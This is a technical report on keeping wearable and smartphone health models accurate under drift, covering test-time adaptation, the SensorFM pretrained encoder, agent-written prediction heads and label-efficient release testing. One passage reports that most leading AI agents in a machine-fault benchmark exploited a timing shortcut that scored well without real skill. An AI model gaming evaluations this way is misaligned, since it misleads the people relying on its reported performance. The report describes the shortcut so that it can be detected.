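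The week also contained perhaps an hour of walking, all of it to the bathroom and the kitchen, and no cycling or stairs. Nothing in the training data preserved the model's ability to tell those activities apart, and the networks that Adaimi and Thomaz tested forgot for the same reason. A service that monitors for social withdrawal has a further problem, which also arises when engineers restart a personal baseline during a depressive episode. The service should notice a week in bed, but the adaptation has made that week look normal.

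### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the released model, which takes only storage. The copy is worth having because, in CRoP's results, the unadapted general model was the best of the three in the unseen setting. Running both versions side by side also shows how far the adapted one has moved from the original, but not which is right when they disagree.

Engineers can also restrict what adaptation may change. For each window, SIGHT moves a prototype at most 0.5% of the way towards the new features, then 1% of the way back to its starting point, so however long the man stays in bed, his "lying" prototype can move only about a third of the way towards its new position. The pull back also acts on activities that are not happening, so with ten-second windows, an hour of lying still erases about 97% of what SIGHT had learned about how he walks. Direct evidence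 that the pull helps is modest. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, F1 fell by 0.008 on HARTH and 0.010 on CAPTURE-24, but these recordings were short, so errors had little time to build up.

A stricter version corrects only the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. Tang's method, REFIT, corrects for differences in how people wear watches and straps. A sensor turned on its strap records the same movement on different axes, and a box-shaped sensor can be mounted in 24 orientations (six faces, each turned in four directions). Moving a watch to the other wrist mirrors the signal, which reverses the sign of one accelerometer axis and of the other two gyroscope axes. REFIT compares simple statistics of the user's data, chiefly the average direction of gravity, with those of the training data. It fits a correction for each type of change on half of the user's data, then applies the one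 that removes the most mismatch on the other half. If the statistics are already within the range of the training users, it changes nothing.

On ten public datasets, REFIT beat every other label-free adaptation method tested and restored most of the accuracy lost when people put sensors back on differently. It can only correct changes that amount to a rotation or reflection. A week in bed also changes the average direction of gravity relative to the wrist, so it would be wise to fit the correction on data from varied days.

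Tang also has the software estimate the model's accuracy from its confidence after the correction, using the method of Garg and colleagues. If the estimate is low, the software stops giving answers and asks the user to put the sensor on again. The estimate distinguished successful from failed corrections far better when it was made after the correction than before it. Because it relies on confidence, it would not catch a model that classifies a man in bed as sitting with high confidence.

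The usual fix for collapse is to reset the model to its released version. Doing this at fixed intervals works, but it also discards whatever the model has learned about the user. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* describes a scheme that resets only when the predictions concentrate in a few classes, and starts with the layers closest to the output, where the corruption is worst. A week in bed would trigger a reset even if every prediction of "lying" were correct, though losing some adaptation then would matter little. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that a reset can do harm when the released model performs badly on the new data, as it might after a change of watch. Its method weakens the pull towards the released model wherever that model seems unreliable. Researchers developed both schemes for image recognition.

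Another precaution is to adapt only on a balanced mix of activities. NOTE, one of the methods in the SIGHT comparison, does this by keeping a balanced queue of recent examples. It still scored 0.557 on HARTH, 11 points below the unadapted model, perhaps because the software has to balance the queue using its own guesses about the activities. The risk monitor of Schirmer and colleagues, designed for models that adapt, could also trigger a reset, but it relies on the model's uncertainty and so has the same blind spot as Tang's test.

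### No labels against a few

The cough study by Ganitidis compares two ways of retraining a model on the same drift. One aligns old and new features with the MMD penalty, and the other adds true labels for the cases where the model was uncertain. The study used two collections of recordings that volunteers had sent in during the pandemic, with self-reported infection status. Each model trained on the first 70% of the recordings and was tested on the remaining 30% in order of date. AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.607 on COVID-19 Sounds and from 0.668 to 0.597 on Coswara. The software retrained the model whenever a drift detector raised an alarm.

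| | COVID-19 Sounds | Coswara |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected, early recordings | 43% | 12% |
| Infected, later recordings | 64% | 80% |
| Largest gain in balanced accuracy, no new labels | 22% | 24% |
| Largest gain in balanced accuracy, new labels | 30% | 60% |

Updating with labels worked better than alignment on both collections. Alignment helped consistently on COVID-19 Sounds, but on Coswara some rounds of it made the model considerably worse for a while. Ganitidis suggests that the large changes in who took part and how many were infected may be the reason. A change in the infection rate could have this effect because, if alignment matched the features perfectly, a model that flagged 12% of the early recordings would also flag 12% of the later ones. With 80 of every 100 people infected in the later recordings, it would miss at least 68 of those 80.

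The size of the advantage is uncertain. The table shows peak gains, and a batch of Coswara recordings could be as small as 20. With 80% infected, such a batch has about four healthy people, and classifying one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by 12.5 points. On COVID-19 Sounds, successive batches shared three of their seven days, so some recordings may have been used for both training and testing.

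It is also unclear whether the number of labels was small. The software counted a case as uncertain if its score was within one standard deviation of the average, which would include about two-thirds of a batch if the scores followed a normal curve. On COVID-19 Sounds, choosing uncertain cases worked better than choosing the same number at random in 36 of 40 batches. Azizi and colleagues found the opposite with household devices, where labels were far scarcer.

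There is similar evidence for stress. Kaur and colleagues adapted a wristband model to three people, using data from one hand while they were either sitting still or moving. They then tested the model in the same setting and in another. Fine-tuning with labels raised F1 by an average of 21 to 36 points, depending on the setting. CoTTA, which used the same data without the labels, raised it by 11 to 26 points, and SHOT, another label-free method, changed it by −4 to +4 points. Three people are too few to rank the methods precisely, and the labels came from tasks designed to cause stress or calm. Still, participants needed to supply labels only once, when they enrolled.

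A few labels can also resolve ambiguities that alignment cannot. In the earlier example, about 50 answers from flagged people were enough to distinguish a doubling of low mood from a rise in false positives. Once engineers know which has happened, they may only need to adjust the threshold.

### Why gains on walking may not carry over to mood

Pseudo-labels are only as accurate as the model that produces them. A mood model with an AUROC of 0.6, about what EmoPhone's best models achieved on familiar people, would get about 43% of its pseudo-labels wrong, assuming that half the answers are "low" and that the scores follow normal curves. Keeping only the most confident tenth would still leave about a third wrong, too many for the correct ones to outweigh reliably.

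Persistence also helps less with mood than with activity. CAPTURE-24 gives 360 windows an hour, and a person's activity stays the same through most of them, so a method like SIGHT can use neighbouring windows to correct an odd prediction. Mood persists too, which is why a person's last answer predicted the next one better than the EmoPhone sensors did. But without that answer, software has only its own previous prediction to work from, and smoothing a series of poor predictions makes them steadier but still poor.

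Walking also looks much the same in most people. It has a regular rhythm, and software can use the direction of gravity to work out which way up the sensor is. Mood has no such fixed reference. As the EmoPhone data showed for calls and messages, the same behaviour can go with different moods in different people, and aligning two people's features would make the model treat days with different moods as the same. Clustering software may well group unlabelled phone data by weekday, place or person, with low mood spread across all the clusters.

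The results for mood itself are mixed. *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (2022), using 329,000 reports from 678 students in eight countries, found that models generalised poorly to countries they had not trained on. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) found that models for a single country, or models given some personal data, often did better than global ones. On EmoPhone's held-out waves, methods that adapted to unlabelled data did slightly worse on average than ordinary models.

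Meegahapola and colleagues report more encouraging results. On their phone data, adversarial adaptation did about as well as fine-tuning with labels from the new country. Fine-tuning was better for energy use, where the labels came from accurate measurements, and they suggest that label quality explains the difference. If they are right, adaptation matched fine-tuning on the phone data as much because self-reports are poor labels as because adaptation works well. A team with noisy mood labels could reasonably try an adversarial method, but it would need some of those labels to check whether the method had helped.

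## Pretrained sensor models and AI agents as maintainers

A pretrained sensor model is a large network that developers train once on unlabelled sensor data. They then keep it fixed and build small task models, called heads, on top of it. Each head turns the network's output into one prediction, such as low mood or high blood pressure. Engineers can refit a head with far fewer labels than they would need to retrain the whole network. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision, can now do much of this refitting.

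### Learning from unlabelled days

Google's SensorFM is the largest pretrained sensor model so far by volume of data. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*. They trained it on Fitbit and Pixel Watch records from five million people, with up to ten weeks per person between September 2024 and September 2025. They report more than a trillion minutes of data. Ten weeks from five million people is only about half a trillion minutes, so the total must count each of the watch's five sensors separately.

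Pretraining hides part of a day and trains the network to fill it in, a method called masked reconstruction:

1. The software lays out one person's day as a grid, with a row for each of 34 signals (heart rate, steps, skin temperature, time in deep sleep and so on) and a column for each minute.
2. It cuts every row into 20-minute patches, which makes 34 × 72 = 2,448 patches.
3. It hides some of them. It may hide 80% at random, or blocks of time, as if the person had taken the watch off, or whole signals, as if a sensor had failed.
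4. The encoder, a network with 12 layers, turns the visible patches into lists of 768 numbers called embeddings. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the hidden values from them.
5. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error on the hidden patches.

Patches missing from the original recording also count as hidden, but the error excludes them because their true values are unknown. To fill in a hidden stretch of heart rate, the network has to use the person's steps, sleep and time of day, so the embeddings come to summarise how these signals are related.

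SensorFM's ability to fill gaps is useful in itself. Removing an hour of data from each day lowered the average daily step count from 6,227 to 5,959, and SensorFM's reconstruction raised it back to 6,208. A service could use this to keep its features stable when people change how often they charge their watches. But an uncharged watch can also be a sign of illness, and reconstructed data looks as normal as recorded data, so engineers should record which values the model supplied.

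### Refitting a head from few labels

To make a prediction about a person, the frozen encoder processes each of their days. Software takes the mean and standard deviation of each of the 768 numbers over all the days, which gives 1,536 numbers per person. It then reduces these to 50 with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people differ most and needs no labels. The head is a logistic regression on the 50 results, z₁ to z₅₀:

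p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₀z₅₀)))

The labels set only the 50 weights and the constant b. The roughly 111 million parameters from pretraining do not change.

Fifty-one parameters are still a lot to fit with few labels. If 10% of people have low mood, a service that receives 70 labels a week collects about 70 positive cases in ten weeks. With fewer positive cases, engineers can refit only b, which moves the threshold, or penalise changes from the old weights.

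Narayanswamy and colleagues tested the heads with 10% to 100% of the available labels. SensorFM outperformed conventional features as the number of labels grew, but with the fewest labels, age, sex, body-mass index and race predicted many conditions well on their own. A team with very few labels should check whether its sensor model predicts better than those four variables alone.

Some models need no labelled examples of the task. The position paper *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites SensorLM, a 2025 model trained on Fitbit data that recognises activities well without them. A service built on such a model could start without labels, but it would need some to measure how often the model was wrong.

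A frozen encoder can also help personalise a model. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) describes software that searches the user's own history for patterns similar to the current one and gives the stress model a summary of what it finds as an extra input. For example, a fast pulse at six in the evening might count as ordinary for somebody who runs home from work. The user supplies no labels, though the stress model still has to be trained on labelled data from other people. A new user has little history to search, so the paper also studies how the method performs as the history grows. The method probably shares a weakness with rolling baselines: if somebody has been stressed every evening for a month, their history contains a month of similar evenings, and the model may treat that stress as normal.

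### How much better than conventional features?

Narayanswamy and colleagues compared SensorFM with conventional features on 35 tasks, using labels from 13,985 people in three studies and the same kind of linear head for both. SensorFM did better on 34 of the tasks. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the yes-or-no tasks.

| Task | Age, sex, body-mass index and race only | Conventional features | SensorFM |
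| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently working | 0.637 | 0.769 | 0.912 |
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 0.594 | 0.773 | 0.819 |
| Depression score of 10 or more (PHQ-8) | 0.653 | 0.682 | 0.726 |
| Anxiety score of 10 or more (GAD-7) | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.698 |
| High blood pressure | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Cardiovascular diagnosis | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| Pre-diabetes | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.704 |

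The gain was between 0.044 and 0.048 on each of the five yes-or-no mental-health tasks. The depression score of 0.726 can't be compared directly with the 0.6 or so that EmoPhone's models reached on familiar people, because the tasks differ. Each person in the Google data has one label, so the model has to tell people apart, while EmoPhone's models had to tell a person's good hours from their bad ones. Stable traits help with the Google task, and SensorFM's embeddings predict a person's age, which does not change with mood, with a correlation of 0.92. Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that a model of differences between people is not a forecast for one person.

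The comparison may also have understated how well conventional features can perform, because the team compressed 680 daily statistics to 50 numbers and fed them to a linear model. Schuetz and colleagues used a stronger model, XGBoost, in their OpenMHC benchmark, which covers 32 outcomes such as diagnoses, blood pressure and well-being. They trained it on 495 hand-made features and compared it with their own rebuilt version of LSM-2, the earlier Google model whose masking method SensorFM uses. The skill score in the next table is the average percentage by which a model reduces the error of a simple linear model.

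| Model | All 32 outcomes | Medical conditions and risk | Mental well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSM-2, rebuilt | +16.5 | −1.3 | +1.6 |
| XGBoost on hand-made features | +12.3 | −1.8 | −6.7 |
| MultiRocket (automatic features) | +8.1 | −4.8 | +1.6 |
| Chronos-2 (general time-series model, fine-tuned) | −3.3 | −9.4 | −2.9 |

The pretrained model, LSM-2, was best overall, with XGBoost close behind. On medical conditions, no model beat the linear model, which used the mean and spread of each signal and had the advantage of being the only model given age, sex and body-mass index. On mental well-being, LSM-2's margin was small relative to its uncertainty, which ranged from −4.2 to +7.2.

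OpenMHC did not test SensorFM itself, and its pretraining data were far smaller, with a median of eight days per person. But the difference in size may matter less than it appears to. When Narayanswamy and colleagues pretrained their largest model on 5,000 people, the average AUROC was 0.634. It rose to 0.692 with 50,000 people, 0.746 with 500,000, and only 0.752 with five million. Data resolution mattered a great deal in OpenMHC. When Schuetz and colleagues gave LSM-2 hourly instead of minute-by-minute data, and the smaller pretraining group that suited hourly data, its skill score fell from about 16.6 to 4.5. If a manufacturer stopped sharing minute-level data, a service could therefore lose most of the benefit of pretraining.

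### Agents that write the heads

SensorFM needs a separate head for every task, and designing 35 of them by hand is slow. Narayanswamy and colleagues gave the work to a "classroom" of five agents, each running a different version of Google's Gemini language model. For each task, the search went like this:

1. Each agent received a prompt with a description of the embeddings and demographic data, summary statistics for the columns, the scoring rule and a working example of a linear head.
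2. The agent wrote a Python function that fits a model to the training people and predicts the labels of others.
3. The system ran the code and returned a score. For yes-or-no tasks, balanced accuracy and F1 counted most.
4. The agent revised its code, for up to 20 rounds. In one version of the experiment, agents whose scores had stalled could study the other agents' solutions.
5. The system kept the solution with the best score.

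The agents ran 30,516 experiments in total. The winning heads were mostly simple. Nearly all reduced the embeddings to 50 to 100 numbers, linear models were more common than nonlinear ones, and just under a quarter combined several models. Newer versions of Gemini wrote better heads on average.

The agents' heads matched or beat the linear head in 16 of 20 classification tasks, including one tie at 0.463 on an existing diagnosis of depression or anxiety, and beat it in 12 of 15 regression tasks. Most of the gains were small, and only two of the classification gains exceeded the standard deviation across the test groups. This is a strict test, because both heads faced the same groups and would tend to do well or badly on the same ones, but the result is still a reason not to judge the heads by their number of wins.

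One of those two gains, the rise in F1 from 0.718 to 0.786 for persistent stress, may also mean little. About 65% of participants met the cut-off for persistent stress, so a head that flagged everybody would have a precision of 0.65, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.785. For three other conditions that most participants had, flagging everybody would beat both the linear head and the agents' heads. The team used F1 because many of the agents' heads gave only a yes or no, which isn't enough to calculate an AUROC. But F1 can rise when a head flags more people without ranking them any better.

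Among the regression tasks, predictions of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk improved most, with the correlation rising from 0.784 to 0.901. Doctors calculate that risk with a formula that uses age and sex, which the agents also had as inputs, so the agents may have matched the formula more closely without extracting more information from the watch data. For the depression, anxiety and stress questionnaires, the correlations changed by less than 0.01 in either direction despite thousands of attempts at a better head, which suggests that the sensor signal or the labels limit accuracy.

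### Guarding against lucky winners

Comparing many heads on few labels tends to select the luckiest one. Suppose a team compares 100 heads on 200 labelled people, and each head has a true error of 15%. Chance alone gives each measured error a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the heads made independent mistakes, the best would appear to have an error of about 9%, but its error on new people would still be 15%. Real heads resemble one another, so the gap between measured and true error would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

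Narayanswamy and colleagues guarded against this by testing each winning head on people the search had not used. They divided the participants in each task into five equal folds and ran a separate search for each fold, using only the other four. Within those four, the agents fitted their heads on 80% of the people and received scores on the remaining 20%. The system then refitted the winning head on all four folds and tested it on the fifth, so the agents' many attempts did not inflate the reported scores.

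The design keeps the score from being inflated but does not ensure that the agent chooses a good head. Only about 35 of the 1,524 people in the cardiovascular task had a diagnosis. An agent's score depended on about six of them, and the final test in each fold depended on seven. With so few cases, the choice between similar heads is close to random.

The search also selected a different head in each fold, so the five test scores show how well the search works on average, rather than how well any one head works. A service releasing a head would rerun the search on all its labels and would need new labels to test the result. The guard also fails if engineers look at the test scores, rewrite the prompt and rerun the search on the same people.

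### What still goes out of date

Narayanswamy and colleagues pretrained a model on data from five million people. They claim only that its shared encoder removes the need to build a complete system for every outcome, which doesn't mean the model can go without maintenance. Their scores come from cross-validation within studies that each lasted between two and ten weeks, so the prediction heads were tested on new people but not on data from later years. One of the three studies, on sleep, ended in January 2024, before the pretraining data began.

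They also warn that SensorFM may not transfer to other makers' devices without further adaptation. Its inputs are one-minute summaries that the watch and its software have already processed, including the manufacturer's own estimate of sleep stages. If a firmware update moves minutes from deep to light sleep, as Fitbit's apparently did in 2017, the embeddings change, which can change all 35 predictions. If each prediction had its own model, the update would affect only the models that use sleep stages.

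Pretraining also does not remove concept shift. The same sensor data produces the same embedding whatever the person's mood, so a prediction head needs labels to learn what a pattern currently means.

Wu and colleagues see a more basic problem. They argue that current pretrained models are static encoders, which turn a short window of data into a fixed label and are poorly suited to conditions that develop over months or years. SensorFM fits this description because it processes one day at a time and its heads use averages over all the days. Someone who was well for three weeks and then ill for one therefore gets much the same average as someone who was ill for the first week and then well for three. Evidence that longer histories help is still limited. In OpenMHC, giving LSM-2 seven days of data instead of one raised its skill at filling gaps from 61.4 to 64.7, but filling gaps is a different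 task from tracking an illness.

### Replacing the encoder

A service will eventually want a newer encoder, perhaps because new watches have new sensors. Replacing the encoder changes the input to every head at once. Suppose the third of the 50 numbers is high for people who sleep irregularly, and the mood head gives it a large positive weight. In a new encoder, the eleventh number may be high for irregular sleepers and the third for people who walk a lot. The old mood head would then flag frequent walkers. Format checks would not detect the error because the new encoder also outputs 50 numbers per person.

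A team can refit the heads without new labels if it has kept the minute-by-minute data of the people who supplied the old ones. It can run those data through the new encoder and fit every head again, which agents could do overnight. A team that kept only the embeddings would have to collect new labels. Heads refitted on old labels still reflect what sensor patterns meant when people gave their answers, so the new encoder does not bring them up to date.

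A company that rents an encoder has less control, because the supplier could replace it without notice. Engineers can detect a replacement by running the same few hundred days of stored sensor data through the encoder every week and checking whether the embeddings have changed.

### Agents for monitoring, diagnosis and retraining

Several teams have built agents that watch a deployed model and respond to drift, though mostly outside health. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) describes one for mobile networks. It compares live inputs and outputs with those from training and raises an alarm if a difference lasts. It then works through a fixed series of repairs, starting with the cheapest:

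1. recompute the mean and spread that the model uses to scale its inputs;
2. fine-tune a small add-on to the model with recent data;
3. after a set number of failed attempts, switch to the most suitable stored model;
4. if there is none, fall back on fixed rules.

The system logs every step. The team tried it in an emulated network and left the choice of statistical test, threshold and waiting time for a later study in real use.

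The order of repairs would be wrong for a mood screener, because rescaling the inputs can hide an illness, as with the man who spent a week in bed. A screener should have people report how they are before it changes anything.

*Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane, 2026) tested a team of agents on the whole cycle, from cleaning data to releasing a model and watching for drift. The agents completed all nine stages with one human approval. They detected drift at once, raised no false alarms and recovered the model's performance. The evidence is weak because the experiment used synthetic data, a single random seed and only one type of injected drift, covariate shift.

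Diagnosis is a promising job for agents because it involves many small experiments. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* proposes a suitable one, reproducing the observed change on old data with known labels. Suppose a screener's inputs shifted after a watch update, just as many new users joined. An agent could apply the update's effect on sleep to the old labelled data and find that the error rises from 15% to 21%. It could then change only the mix of users and find that the error rises to 16%. Because the update adds more error, the first repair would be to convert the sleep data. In experiments with simulated faults, separating data faults from population changes in this way generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and the gain from a repair. The method can reproduce only changes that show in the inputs.

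### What a benchmark on machines adds

The strongest evidence that agents can build good models for new settings comes from industrial equipment. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) gave agents two hours to build a predictor of faults or wear from sensor data, then tested it on machines the agents had never seen. The benchmark, from November 2026, covers 24 public datasets on bearings, batteries, engines and other equipment. A predictor's score is the share of a simple baseline's error that it removes.

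GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, removed 43% of the error, and the weakest of the four leading agents removed 31%. The best conventional software for automatic model-building removed 19%. Astra also implemented 20 published methods, which produced 30 predictors, and only 6 of those beat its own designs. Astra averaged 32 minutes of active work per run. The best designs were mostly simple, like the SensorFM heads, and only 6 of Astra's 58 used a neural network.

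The benchmark covers machines, and every task came with reliable labels from similar machines. People, by contrast, skip questionnaires and change their routines, for example by starting a night job. The agents also built each predictor only once, so the results don't show how well they would monitor or retrain it over time. Even under these easier conditions, nearly one in ten of Astra's runs produced a predictor worse than the baseline, so a service would have to test whatever an agent delivers.

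AI agents can score well on sensor data by using the timing of events, which is a direct warning for behavioural sensing. In one dataset on air-handling units, the researchers who collected the data had introduced faults on the same schedule in every unit, so an agent could identify the faults from the date and time alone. Most of the leading agents found and used this shortcut, and testing did not reveal it because the test units shared the schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

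Mood studies have similar schedules. If all students fill in a depression questionnaire just before examinations in late April, a model can learn to predict low mood from the date, and it will do well on held-out students from the same year. SensorFM's encoder receives the day of the year as an input, so a head could in principle learn this. Schuetz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether models in OpenMHC use the device or the collection period as a shortcut. Engineers can adapt the clock test by shifting each test person's dates at random and checking whether the score drops.

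Privacy may also prevent hospitals from using the best agents. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company would, for now, have to rely on open models small enough to run on a local computer. Chen and colleagues tested two of these, which removed only 14% and 17% of the error. A possible compromise is the set-up in the SensorFM search, where the prompt contained summary statistics of the columns instead of individual records. The hospital could run the agent's code on its own machines and return only the scores.

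### Which jobs agents can take over

Agents can already do most of the engineering in the eight jobs of the maintenance cycle, but each job contains some work that only people can do.

| Job | What agents can do | What still needs people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect | Adapt the app and data pipeline to new devices | Wearing and charging the device, giving permission |
| Check data quality | Write and run the checks, trace a fault to an update | Saying why a person's data stopped |
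| Monitor | Compare inputs and scores, calculate error estimates | True labels, and a tolerance for error |
| Diagnose | Reproduce suspected faults on old labelled data | Answers that separate a changed routine from a changed mood |
| Relabel | Choose whom to ask and when | The answers |
| Update | Refit heads, write and compare new ones | Labels from the current period |
| Test | Run the comparisons, look for shortcuts | Unused labels, and a judgement of which errors matter |
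| Release | Package the new version, restore the old one | Approval by somebody accountable |

Expert opinion on a system's output cannot replace labels. Narayanswamy and colleagues asked four physicians to rate health summaries that a language model had written for 31 people. Ratings were about the same whether the summaries drew on SensorFM's predictions or on true measurements. But the true measurements covered only metabolic markers, and the physicians were told to ignore predictions about conditions missing from the patient's data. A wrong prediction of depression could therefore have left the rating unchanged.

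*Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review, warns that agents can themselves degrade unnoticed as data or tasks change unless they are explicitly monitored. A service can limit this risk by deploying the code an agent wrote and keeping the agent out of daily operation, because a fixed head gives the same answer to the same data even after the language model changes.

Automating engineering work can also use up labels faster. An agent could search for a better head every week, but with only 50 random labels a week, its error estimates would have a standard error of about five percentage points, and most of the apparent improvements would be due to chance. If it waited three months and searched once, it would have about 650 labels and a standard error of 1.4 points.

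## Testing and releasing an updated model

An AI agent can produce a new version of a model overnight. Deciding whether a new version is needed and collecting enough true labels to show that it is no worse than the old one both take much longer.

### When to update

Some services update on a schedule, for example every three months. A schedule is easy to plan around, but it replaces models that still work, and every replacement uses up test labels and disturbs users' records. Updating only after an alarm avoids needless releases but delays the fix, because the alarm can come a month after the error has doubled, and engineers then still have to build and test the new version.

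Another rule compares costs. An update is worth making if

fall in error × decisions per year × cost of an error > cost of labels, testing and release

Suppose a screener makes one decision a month for each of 300 users, retraining would lower its error rate from 25% to 20%, and each error wastes 20 minutes of somebody's time. The update would prevent 180 errors a year and save 60 hours. Collecting 690 test labels at three minutes each takes about 35 hours, and staff might spend another 20 reviewing errors and learning what the new scores mean, so the update would save only about 5 hours overall in its first year. With 30,000 users it would save 6,000 hours for the same number of test labels, so large services can justify updating far more often. This calculation leaves out the harm of missed illness, which is hard to value in hours and may justify an update on its own.

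Makers of medical devices may have to decide in advance when to retrain a model. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration asks them to name their triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, observed drift or a fixed interval.

### Repairing the data feed instead

An alarm should lead to a diagnosis before any retraining. Naveed and colleagues point out that faults in data preparation can pass unnoticed into an otherwise sound model.

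If an app update starts sending sleep in hours instead of minutes, a student who slept seven hours will appear to have slept seven minutes, and the screener's error will jump. The right response is to correct the units and recompute the affected scores, which needs no labels. Retraining on the new data would reduce the error, but once engineers corrected the app, the retrained model would treat the same night as 420 hours of sleep. Returning to an earlier model would not help either, because it would receive the same faulty data.

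| Cause of the alarm | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Fault in the data feed | Repair the feed, recompute the affected scores, keep the model |
| New device or firmware | Convert the new readings to the old scale, and retrain if that fails |
| The condition has become more common | Adjust the probabilities or the threshold |
| The same data now go with different labels | Collect new labels and retrain |
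| People answer the questionnaire differently | Check against a clinician's interview before using the new labels |

### The release steps

1. **Keep recent labels out of training.** Engineers set aside the newest true labels from a random sample of users and train the new version on older ones.
2. **Replay.** Both versions score the stored sensor data that go with those labels, and engineers compare their errors.
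3. **Run side by side.** Both versions score live data, but users and staff see only the old version's scores.
4. **Release to a few users.** Engineers pick them at random and compare them with everybody else.
5. **Release to all, and keep the old version ready to restore.**

If engineers retrain once more after the first two steps, using every label including the test labels, the new model will probably be a little better, but nobody will have tested it.

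The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the last one. If engineers compared it only with the last one and tolerated a three-point loss in accuracy each time, accuracy could fall 15 points over five updates without a single failed test. The original may have gone out of date, so the service also needs a fixed minimum accuracy.

Another risk is that random variation in training can produce a poor model. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person in a mine using a phone's magnetic sensor. They trained the same designs many times, and one design passed a test based on its average result although its worst 5% of runs scored far below chance. They therefore base the release decision on the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of runs exceed. Models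 from a design that did well by this standard still worked 34 months later, with a new phone and a person who was not in the training data. Their 5% quantile for precision was 0.39, about 16 times chance.

Although the rule comes from work on locating people in a mine rather than behavioural sensing, it suits services that give each user a personal model. With 1,000 users, about 50 would receive a model from the worst 5% of runs, and nobody has enough labels to test each model. A service with one general model can test the exact copy it will release.

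Running the old and new versions side by side catches faults that tests on stored data miss, such as a live program that computes a feature differently from the training program. A small release to 5% of 300 users reaches 15 people, enough to notice crashes and missing scores but not a change in accuracy. With 30,000 users, 5% is 1,500 people. If the old version flags 17% of users, the flag rate among those 1,500 has a standard error of about one percentage point, so engineers would probably notice a shift of three points.

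To be able to restore the old version of a model, engineers have to keep its weights, the code that computes its features, its threshold and each user's stored baseline. They should also decide beforehand what would make them go back. They cannot go back if the old version no longer runs, for example because phones have stopped supplying one of its inputs. After a return to the old version, staff also have to recheck anyone whom the withdrawn version flagged or cleared.

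### How many labels a safe release needs

Both versions answer for the same people, so engineers can compare them case by case. Each labelled case counts as +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is the difference in accuracy. To show that the new version is not worse by more than a margin δ, the engineers need

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ψ / δ²

Here ψ is the share of cases on which exactly one of the two versions is right. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives a version that is worse by δ a 5% chance of passing, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an equally accurate version an 80% chance. With ψ at 10% and δ at three percentage points, n is about 690.

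In a sample of that size, one version would be right and the other wrong on about 69 cases. The new version passes if it is right on at least 31 of these. If engineers instead tested each version on different people, they would need about 1,750 labels per version, assuming both had an error rate of 15%.

| Share of cases where one version is right | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points |
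| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 770 | 340 | 120 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 690 | 250 |
| 20% | 3,090 | 1,370 | 490 |

Collecting 690 labels at 70 a week takes about ten weeks. Engineers can test the new version on the random labels already used for monitoring, provided they kept those labels out of training. But the new version then learns nothing from the latest ten weeks of labels, which matters most when the drift is recent.

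To compare two versions of a model on a yes-or-no task, the service needs labels only for the cases where they disagree. Exactly one version is right in each of those cases, and software can find them without labels. If both versions score 690 randomly chosen people and disagree on about 69, staff need to ask only those 69. A service with 3,000 users could finish this in days. One with 300 users, each scored once a month, would still need ten weeks to reach 690 cases, but could use the other nine-tenths of its questions elsewhere. The replies do not show either version's overall error rate, so they cannot replace the monitor's random labels. Because so few people are asked, a handful who do not reply could also change the result.

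The formula assumes independent cases, but 690 cases from 300 users include repeated answers from the same people. If two results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the service needs about 1,020 labels. If the correlation is 0.5, no number of labels from these 300 users is enough to show that the result would hold for future users, because they are equivalent to at most 600 independent cases, fewer than the 690 required.

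### Checking each subgroup

A new version can match the old one on average but be worse for one group. Checking four groups separately, with the same margin and the same share of disagreements, takes 690 labels per group, or 2,760 in total. Even then, a version that was equally good for every group would pass all four checks only about 41% of the time, because it has an 80% chance of passing each one. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 1,170 labels per group, or 4,700 in total, which is 67 weeks of labels. A five-point margin for each group cuts the total to about 1,690 labels, or 24 weeks, but a group could then lose nearly five points unnoticed.

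Testing takes longest for small groups, because a random sample has to contain 6,900 people to include 690 from a group that makes up 10% of users. If people with low mood are 10% of users, checking the new version's sensitivity to within three points would therefore take almost two years. Asking only about cases where the versions differ reduces the number of questions, but not the number of people the service has to score.

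Some evidence suggests that performance differs between groups. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered Behavioral Sensing for Student Support*, tested eight of the depression algorithms that Xu and colleagues had rebuilt on all four GLOBEM cohorts. Zhang compared accuracy, missed cases and false flags by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college. Every algorithm showed a significant difference for at least some groups, and none was consistently fair. The more accurate algorithms tended to show fewer differences.

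Zhang reports the significance of these differences but not their size, so it is unclear how many students they affected. The 2020 cohort showed the fewest differences, and Zhang suggests this may be because the pandemic outweighed other influences. That cohort was also the smallest, which makes real differences harder to detect.

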